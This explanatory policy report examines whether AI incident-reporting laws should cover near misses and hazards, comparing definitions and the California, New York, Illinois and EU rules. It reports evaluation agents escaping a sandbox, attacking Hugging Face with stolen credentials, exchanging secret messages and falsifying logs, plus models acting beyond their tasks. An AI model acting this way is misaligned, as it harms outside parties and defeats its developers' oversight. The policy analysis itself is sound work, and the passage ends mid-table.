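# Whether AI reporting laws should mandate near-miss and hazard reporting

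## Hazards, near misses and harm as reporting triggers

An incident reporting law requires a company to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong, or might go wrong, with its product or plant. Regulators use the reports to find defects before they hurt more people, and sometimes to decide whom to penalise. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had such laws. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical US industries to see what AI regulators could borrow.

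AI reporting laws are new. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with a reporting mandate specific to general-purpose AI (models that serve many purposes, such as the large language models behind chatbots): China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since joined them. Each law must define a reporting trigger, the condition that obliges someone to file a report. Much of the debate over triggers is about timing, because a dangerous flaw usually exists for a while before it hurts anyone.

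### From hazard to harm

Suppose a software company builds an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to clean up its test databases. The engineer who sets it up gives it a password that also opens customers' live databases, including a hospital's. Nothing has happened yet, but the excess access is a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to harm. The company then runs the agent every night.

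A month later the agent mistakes the hospital's treatment schedule for old test data and sends a command to delete it. The command fails because a backup happens to have locked the database at that minute. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The following week the agent makes the same mistake while no backup is running. The command deletes the schedule, the hospital cancels two days of treatment, and a dialysis patient becomes seriously ill, which makes this a harm event. The fault and the command were the same both times, and only the backup prevented harm the first time, which is why safety engineers think near misses are worth studying.

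The example is hypothetical but plausible. In July 2026, two leading developers and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) each described capability tests in which agents had acted against real people and systems without permission, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

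Wei and Heim put these stages on a four-step scale that they call the level of risk materialization, which divides the hazard stage in two. A hazard proper is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. It becomes a "situation" once the system is in an environment where it could cause that harm, which in the example happens on the night the company switches the agent on. They group hazards and situations as "issues", and near misses and harm events as "incidents".

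The grouping matters in practice because people find hazards and near misses in different ways. An engineer reviewing permissions or a red team (people who attack a system on purpose to expose its faults) could discover the excess access before the agent ran. People discover a near miss only if someone notices the failed command in the logs after the system has run.

Under their definition, harm in a near miss fails to occur "generally due to some circumstances beyond the system's control". Their example is a political deepfake that social media platforms take down before it spreads. Harm averted by a lucky backup also fits. If the company's own permission check had blocked the command, however, the event could be classed as either a near miss or a safeguard doing its job, and a company that has to file reports will tend towards the second reading.

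### Where the definitions disagree

The best-known alternative comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out its definitions, which distinguish actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI incident involves a graver form of these harms, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events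 in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead" to an incident.

| What happens in the example | Wei and Heim | Perset and Aranda, for the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the password but is not yet running | Hazard (an issue) | AI hazard |
| The agent runs every night with the password | Situation (an issue) | AI hazard |
| The deletion command fails | Near miss (an incident) | AI hazard |
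| The deletion succeeds and a patient becomes seriously ill | Harm event (an incident) | Serious AI incident |

The disagreement in the third row matters most for a law. The OECD treats a near miss as a kind of hazard, while Wei and Heim treat it as a kind of incident and acknowledge that the two schemes are inconsistent. A legislature that copied the OECD's "AI incident" into a reporting duty would leave near misses out. If it copied "AI hazard" as well, it would cover near misses but also hazards such as a password that grants too much access, because the OECD has no term that covers only near misses. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's model reporting form, which is designed for both mandatory and voluntary schemes and also does not separate near misses from other hazards. The form's severity field offers hazard,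 serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, so an official who wanted to count near misses would have to read the free-text descriptions.

The phrase "could plausibly lead" refers to the future, which suits a newly found flaw. Calling something a near miss is a judgement about how close a past event came to causing harm. If the company revokes the password the morning after the failed command, the command can arguably no longer plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD addresses this in a clarifying note that classes events that "could have led" to an incident as hazards. A statute that adopted the definition without the note would leave it unclear whether such events count.

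The OECD's wording is broader than Wei and Heim's in one respect: it covers circumstances and series of events, so an accumulation of small harms can amount to a serious incident. Wei and Heim treat incidents as events, but some harms cannot be tied to a single event. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of psychological harm from long use of chatbots, which has no clear beginning and no single occurrence to report.

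The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and lists the boundary between a near miss and a realised incident among the questions still open.

### The parts of a trigger clause

A reporting trigger needs more than a definition. An invented but typical clause might read: "A developer that knows its AI system has caused death or serious injury, other than in a test designed to provoke the behaviour, shall notify the agency within fifteen days." Drafting this clause involves five choices, each of which affects how many reports the agency receives and how soon.

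A harm trigger requires reports of events that have a harmful outcome. Wei and Heim note that drafters can instead list reportable incident types, set thresholds based on system behaviours or procedural violations, or invite reports of any possible issue. Whichever they choose, drafters also have to define what counts as one event. If a deletion command that would have caused harm fails thirty nights in a row, the company could count one near miss or thirty, and Sidhu and colleagues found no agreed way of counting.

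The clause sets a severity threshold, the level of harm below which no report is due. A company can measure the damage from a harm event, at least in principle, but a near miss or a hazard causes no damage, so the threshold has to apply to an estimate of possible harm. Actual and possible harm can differ widely. When Gomez and colleagues applied a set of escalation criteria to ten incidents, they scored a database exposure on a platform for AI agents at 2 to 3 for the harm it did and 4 to 5 for the harm it could have done had someone exploited it, on a scale where 4 is "severe" and 5 is "catastrophic". A clause with its threshold at "severe" would require a report of that exposure only if the law based the threshold on possible harm.

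A reporting trigger requires a state of knowledge. "Knows" is the easiest standard to apply, but a company can escape it by not reading its logs. "Suspects" brings reports earlier but produces more false alarms. "Should know" removes the excuse of not looking, which in effect obliges the company to monitor its systems. The choice matters for AI because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent. Near misses are harder to recognize because the company may need to know more than one fact. For example, it may have to know both that a command failed and that the target was a hospital's live schedule, while the employee who sees the error message may know only that the command failed.

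Developers routinely provoke bad behaviour in tests, so a law that made every successful provocation reportable would mostly produce records of ordinary testing. California's statute therefore excludes deceptive behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. A blanket exclusion for "testing" would be too broad. The UK institute's nineteen events happened during tests, but an agent that acts against real people outside the test is not doing what the testers were trying to elicit, and a blanket exclusion would leave that behaviour unreported.

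Companies do use such gaps. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Under those exemptions, companies did not report breaches in which the thief also took the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed the loophole.

The last element is the deadline. The EU's AI Act allows two, ten or fifteen days, depending on the harm. For hazards, setting the length of the period is less of a problem than deciding when it starts, because a hazard has no date. The password had been too powerful for a month before anything happened. The period can only start when someone finds the flaw or decides that it is serious enough to report, and the second option lets the company delay reporting by delaying the decision. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short notice soon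 after discovery and the findings of the investigation later.

### Learning and accountability

Governments want reports for two main reasons. The first is learning from what went wrong, so that engineers and regulators can change products and procedures to prevent it from happening again. The second is accountability, both to make those responsible for harm correct it or pay for it and to deter others from carelessness. Wei and Heim found that few systems in practice pursue both goals at once, because the two tend to require opposite designs.

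A reporting system meant for learning should have a low trigger, because severe accidents are too rare to teach much and most of the information comes from events that harmed nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. It is unknown whether AI systems fail in similar proportions, and Wei and Heim make the point conditionally. A learning system can also tolerate an imprecise boundary for what must be reported, since a trivial report wastes only a little of the agency's time.

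Using reports to hold companies accountable favours a higher trigger, closer to harm that an agency can prove. A company facing a fine is entitled to know in advance what it had to report, and actual harm is much easier to establish than harm that could have happened. Fear of punishment also changes what people write down, because a near-miss report amounts to admitting that the product has a dangerous fault that outsiders might never have learned about. Wei and Heim describe a consensus in the literature that self-reporting of near misses should not be punished.

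They also recount that when the US road safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents car manufacturers had to hand over, the manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its vehicles over a fault it had denied. A near-miss clause depends on the words "could have", which would give a reluctant company at least as much to argue about.

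Still, the two purposes tend to conflict but don't always. Kesari also found that mandatory reporting of breaches to state attorneys general, which was designed for accountability, cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices. Expecting to have to report can make a company more careful, and that might be true for near misses as well.

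### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, distinguish mandatory reporting, in which regulations direct organisations to report certain incidents, from voluntary reporting, which an agency or professional body permits and encourages. They also include citizen reporting by members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Only a mandatory scheme has a trigger in the strict sense, because a voluntary scheme can invite reports of anything.

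In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, mandates mostly cover severe harm, and near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. Supporters of a near-miss mandate for AI therefore need to show that it would work better than a less burdensome system, in which the law requires reports of serious harm and a voluntary channel collects the rest.

The success of that arrangement would depend on whether AI companies used the channel. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare. A voluntary scheme for US railways, modelled on a successful one in aviation, attracted 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because they compete hard and already disclose little about their models.

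### The choice

Most AI laws and official definitions so far start from harm that has occurred, although California's also cover one kind of event that can be reportable before anyone is hurt, a model deceiving its own developer. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, treats explicit coverage of near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks as a separate criterion from whether a reporting duty exists.

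A legislature can require reports of harm alone, of harm and near misses, or of harm, near misses and hazards. Under a harm-only law, the agency in the example would learn about the agent only after the patient had fallen ill. Under a near-miss law, it would learn a week earlier, provided that someone at the company noticed the failed command and understood what the command had nearly done. If the law also covered hazards, the agency could receive a report before the agent had run at all, but it would also receive reports of every over-broad password that other companies had found that month, and would have to work out which ones mattered.

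## What enacted AI laws require to be reported

Three US states and the European Union have enacted laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to these developers since August 2025, although the European Commission could not enforce their obligations until August 2026. All four laws mainly require developers to report harm that has already happened.

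The definitions had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to the office.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and its engineers had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might be storing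 the answers to the test, and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own evaluation.

METR, an independent evaluator, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left one another secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. It also reports that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

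The intrusion was a harm event even though nobody was physically hurt, because the agents compromised a real company. The escape from the sandbox was a near miss until the agents reached Hugging Face. A law limited to harm could have covered the intrusion if its severity threshold had been low enough, but only a near-miss or hazard trigger could have required a report before the agents attacked anyone.

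### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

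An event meets the definition if it satisfies any one of four criteria. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records the wording two months before the bill passed, when three of the criteria were broader.

| Limb | Condition in July 2025 | Condition as enacted | Does the enacted limb need harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal | None | Death or bodily injury results | Yes |
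| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results | Harm results | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, and the manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

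Weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the July wording, a theft of weights was reportable even if it harmed nobody. Under the enacted wording, a developer that discovers a theft does not have to report it under this provision until someone dies or is injured as a result. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the developer may be unable to connect the injury to the theft. The provision did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which injured nobody.

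The provision on catastrophic risk has a much higher threshold. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The agents carried out a cyberattack without oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. But a risk of mass casualties most naturally "materialises" when the casualties occur, and there was no harm on that scale.

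OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, so the incident fell outside the loss-of-control provision only because no one was injured. The July wording would probably have covered the intrusion, since a company whose systems have been breached has to pay for the investigation and repairs. The change from that wording may alone have decided whether the incident was reportable. It raised the severity threshold for harm events and had nothing to do with near misses.

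### The deception limb and the test exclusion

The deception limb is the only one that can require a report before anyone has been hurt, and whether it covered the intrusion is less clear than the state's answer suggests. During an evaluation, the agents hid messages and falsified logs, which looks like the use of deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring. The law excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer. That exclusion is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, so on the text, the falsified logs can still count.

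Some cases will be harder to classify. KQED also reports that an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet without being asked. The researcher had elicited the escape but arguably not what followed. If the later steps had included deceiving Anthropic, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the test was designed to elicit them.

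The final condition is that the deception must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The act does not define the baseline for that increase or how large it must be to count as material. One could argue that agents able to coordinate an attack on an outside company while hiding their tracks have shown a greater risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack. One could also argue that the agents were trying to get test answers, that Hugging Face stopped them within hours, and that the incident is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties. Public guidance from the Office of Emergency Services does not settle the question. Its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, restates the duty to report and refers developers to the statute.

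At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The quotation does not specify which condition was not met. METR did not publish its findings about falsified logs, which are the most relevant to deception, until later that month. The 15-day reporting period starts when a critical safety incident is discovered. A developer that rightly concludes in July that it has nothing to report could therefore have to report in August if its investigation finds that the models deceived it.

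A spokesperson for the office defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It is reasonable to leave out ordinary hacks of AI companies, because other laws deal with those. But in this incident the company's own models carried out the attack. The law could require developers to report attacks by their own models without also covering ordinary hacks.

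Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for a report when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. A high threshold makes compliance hard to check. If the state expects no reports, receiving none could mean either that nothing reportable happened or that companies ignored the law.

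According to the act's findings, timely reports let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. This purpose is more ambitious, closer to early warning than to recording injuries. A press release from the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, likewise lists "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers must report. Under the enacted definition, however, neither is reportable unless it involves the required harm or deception that meets the conditions above.

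### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now uses the same four limbs almost word for word. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the version lawmakers passed in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the four limbs too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. Illinois delays some duties, such as independent audits, until 2028, but not incident reporting.

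All three states' laws would therefore treat the Hugging Face intrusion the same way. Illinois enacted its definition about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, so Illinois legislators could not have learned from the case.

The states differ more on when a report is due. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York gives them 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The reasonable-belief standard limits a company's ability to postpone the deadline by delaying its determination, but New York does not specify that the earlier starting point governs, so a company that reports late could argue for the later one. Illinois avoids this ambiguity by using only the reasonable-belief standard.

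None of these deadlines starts until the developer learns of a possible incident, so a developer cannot miss one by ignoring its logs. A large developer that ignores them might, however, violate its own published safety framework, which it is required to follow. In New York and Illinois, the fines for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no stated fine if they don't.

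### The wider definitions that lawmakers dropped

Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed bills with much wider triggers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, required reports within 72 hours. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by means of any of four things:

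- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested
- the theft, escape, malicious use or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm

Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, or other comparably grave harm. An event that made such harm more likely qualified even if the harm did not occur.

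The RAISE Act as first passed in 2025 used nearly the same list. It defined a safety incident as either a known case of critical harm or a listed event that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The two phrases could give different results. Under SB 1047, the incident had to increase the risk. OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion did not, because the models could already escape and the test only revealed this, and that the risk was lower than before once engineers had fixed the flaw. Under New York's wording, the incident had to be evidence of a higher risk, which an escape from a sandbox clearly can be. This suits near misses better, because the reason to report one is usually what it reveals. SB 53's deception clause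 uses the word "demonstrates", which follows New York's approach.

The intrusion would very likely have been reportable under the 2025 RAISE wording. The models acted autonomously and not at a user's request, the sandbox was a technical control that failed critically, and the result was an unsupervised cyberattack on a real company. The sandbox escape alone might have qualified, and a report of it might have warned Hugging Face in time, but only if OpenAI had noticed and understood the escape within days. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would also have covered the intrusion. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have made the argument about revealed risk.

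The breadth of these definitions was also a drawback, because AI agents constantly do things their users did not request, most of them trivial. The bills relied almost entirely on the words "demonstrably" and "demonstrable evidence" to narrow what had to be reported, and neither bill defined them. Developers could therefore have defended very different readings, with a cautious one reporting hundreds of oddities and a less cautious one reporting none.

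The recorded reasons for narrowing the triggers have little to do with this problem. In his veto message, as quoted by KQED and the committee's July analysis, Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused only on the largest and most expensive models and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Neither objection concerns incident reporting. According to the committee's September 2025 analysis, SB 53 was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". One of the listed changes was that some kinds of incident would count only if they caused actual harm. The bill's opponents at that point included two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress.

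California's SB 53 was the main influence on New York's RAISE Act. Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text that Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes as nearly verbatim SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to veto the bill unless legislators accepted a rewrite. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* adds that industry groups lobbied hard for the changes. Legislators kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Hochul had proposed extending to 15 days, but gave up the broader trigger for reporting.

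The harm-based definition that the three states share seems to have come from one compromise, made in Sacramento in the last weeks of a session, which the other two states then adopted. Uniformity helps companies, which would otherwise have to apply several definitions to the same event, but it is not evidence that this definition is the right one.

### The EU's serious incidents

The EU AI Act also defines reportable incidents by the harm they lead to, but it covers more kinds of harm. Under Article 3(49), a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious injury to one person qualifies,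 as does serious property damage without injury, which none of the American laws covers unless the damage exceeds $1 billion.

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report them to national authorities. The Commission published draft guidance on this article in September 2025. Article 55 requires frontier developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

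The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, replaces that phrase with fixed deadlines. Signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for the remaining harms. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems, even if no one is injured, whereas the American states now require a report of that event only if it involves death or injury. The Code cannot extend the Act, so if a breach causes none of the four outcomes in Article 3(49), the signatory's obligation to report it comes only from its commitment to the Code.

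OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU, and commentators disagree about whether it had to. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the EU AI Act required one. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that similar incidents in the future may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers such cases.

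The Act's list of outcomes and its Article 2(8) both leave room for that dispute. A breach could count as serious harm to property, or as an infringement of data protection obligations if the agents took personal data, but in July it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer data. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply. The Commission's guidelines weaken that argument because they treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run.

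The same uncertainty affects which events developers report. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI submitted no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before developers have to report it.

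The EU can also request information from companies directly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent formal requests to both companies about their summer incidents after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. This power helps when an incident falls outside the reporting trigger, but the regulator has to know that something happened before it can ask. In these cases it knew because the companies had gone public.

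### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Under the proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of an AI control company, who warned that such rules would burden smaller competitors and protect OpenAI's lead, but said the safeguards might be needed anyway.

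The word "could" would bring some near misses into the law for the first time. The rest of the wording closely follows the incident OpenAI had just had. It would cover an attack on another company's confidential data, but not an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring or damaged a third party's systems without exposing secrets.

The emphasis on training and evaluation is also slightly misplaced. SB 53's duty to report applies whether or not the developer has released the model, and the state's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use. The intrusion fell outside three of the law's four categories of reportable incident because nobody was injured, and perhaps outside the fourth because of its condition about catastrophic risk. Extending the law to earlier stages of development without changing those conditions would not have changed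 whether the intrusion had to be reported.

California does not appear to have amended the definition. The legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights laws on AI auditing, children's safety and data brokers among the bills Newsom signed by the 30 September deadline, but no change to incident reporting by frontier developers. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still identified a need for California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

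SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine who must report ("frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer"), but not of "critical safety incident", which determines what they must report. This is narrower than Newsom's office suggested when it told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". New York and Illinois instruct their agencies to recommend any updates to the law as a whole, but the agencies' first reports are due in January 2028 and January 2029.

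### The White House's demand for disclosure

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, although bills pending in Congress would create one. Public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, and state laws require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to report it under any of these rules.

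In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the announcement was prompted by a disclosure from Anthropic. A model the company was testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but it found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

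The demand does not appear to be legally binding. A task force cannot create a legal duty to report simply by announcing one, and Hoefer mentions no statute, regulation or penalty behind it. The task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Developers may well comply, since few would want to be caught hiding an incident from the White House. But that pressure still leaves them to decide what counts as an incident.

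Days later, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave a more careful definition. As Hoefer explains, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the developer is affected. By this definition, the Hugging Face intrusion was a control incident as soon as the agents left the sandbox. The guidance separately defines a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It sets up channels for sharing information about both kinds of event with the three agencies, but developers are not required to use them.

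Even a binding duty of immediate disclosure would have helped little in another case that Anthropic disclosed that month, because most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the incident. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect it until late September, and notified the police in early October.

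## Why waiting for harm may be too late for catastrophic risks

Under the catastrophic-risk part of the three state laws, the duty to report begins only after the catastrophe has happened. The case for an earlier trigger is that the worst accidents are rare, so a regulator who receives only reports of harm has almost nothing to learn from. Some of these accidents may also be irreversible, in which case a report made afterward comes too late. But accidents usually have precursors, which are events or conditions that complete part of the path to disaster, and these are much more common. If precursors share causes with the accidents they resemble, a regulator can learn from them and act before the first disaster.

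These steps are not equally secure. The claim about rarity is close to arithmetic, while safety researchers have argued about shared causes for decades.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Most product regulation can tolerate a first accident. If a crash reveals a faulty brake, the manufacturer can recall the other cars. But nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, or a pathogen that someone built with the model's help.

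The argument against waiting for harm applies to fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. A billion dollars of property damage counts as catastrophic under the state laws, but people can rebuild property. For everyday harms, such as a hiring system unfairly rejecting an applicant, reports of actual harm may arrive often and early enough to be useful.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, describes this problem as an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Governments may adopt useless measures if they act early on thin evidence, but mitigation may become impossible if they wait. The California report argues that policy can rest on prediction as well as observed harm, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would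 do. This comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because physicists understand bombs well, whereas experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Their example from the early internet is closer to the situation in AI. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. Researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses long before. Policymakers dealt with individual incidents but left the design unchanged, and by the time the internet became commercial the flaws were very hard to remove. This supports acting early, but it also suggests that warnings are not enough, since the earlier ones led to little action.

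### How little a quiet record proves

Surgeons face a similar problem when they report that a new operation has killed nobody. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) restates a rule of thumb for estimating how high the risk could still be. If each operation has probability p of causing a death, the chance of no deaths in n operations is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest risk compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can therefore rule out a death rate much above 3 percent, but not one of 2 percent.

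The rule also works for time. Three years without a catastrophe are 1,095 days without one, which gives an upper bound of 3/1,095 catastrophes a day, or one a year. In general, n years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 3/n a year, so it would take 300 such years to lower the bound to one a century.

The bound is a worst case, not a forecast. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) proposes 2/(5n) as a better single estimate after n years without an event. For three years, that is about 0.13 a year, or one catastrophe every seven or eight years. Neither number measures the real danger from AI, because both are based only on how long we have gone without a catastrophe. Someone with good independent reasons to think the risk is tiny can still think so, but the absence of catastrophes so far adds very little support.

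### What precursors add

The yearly rate of catastrophes equals the yearly rate of precursors multiplied by q, the chance that any one precursor turns into a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI developers together have twelve serious near misses a year and that q is between 0.001 and 0.05.

| Value of q | Catastrophes a year | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
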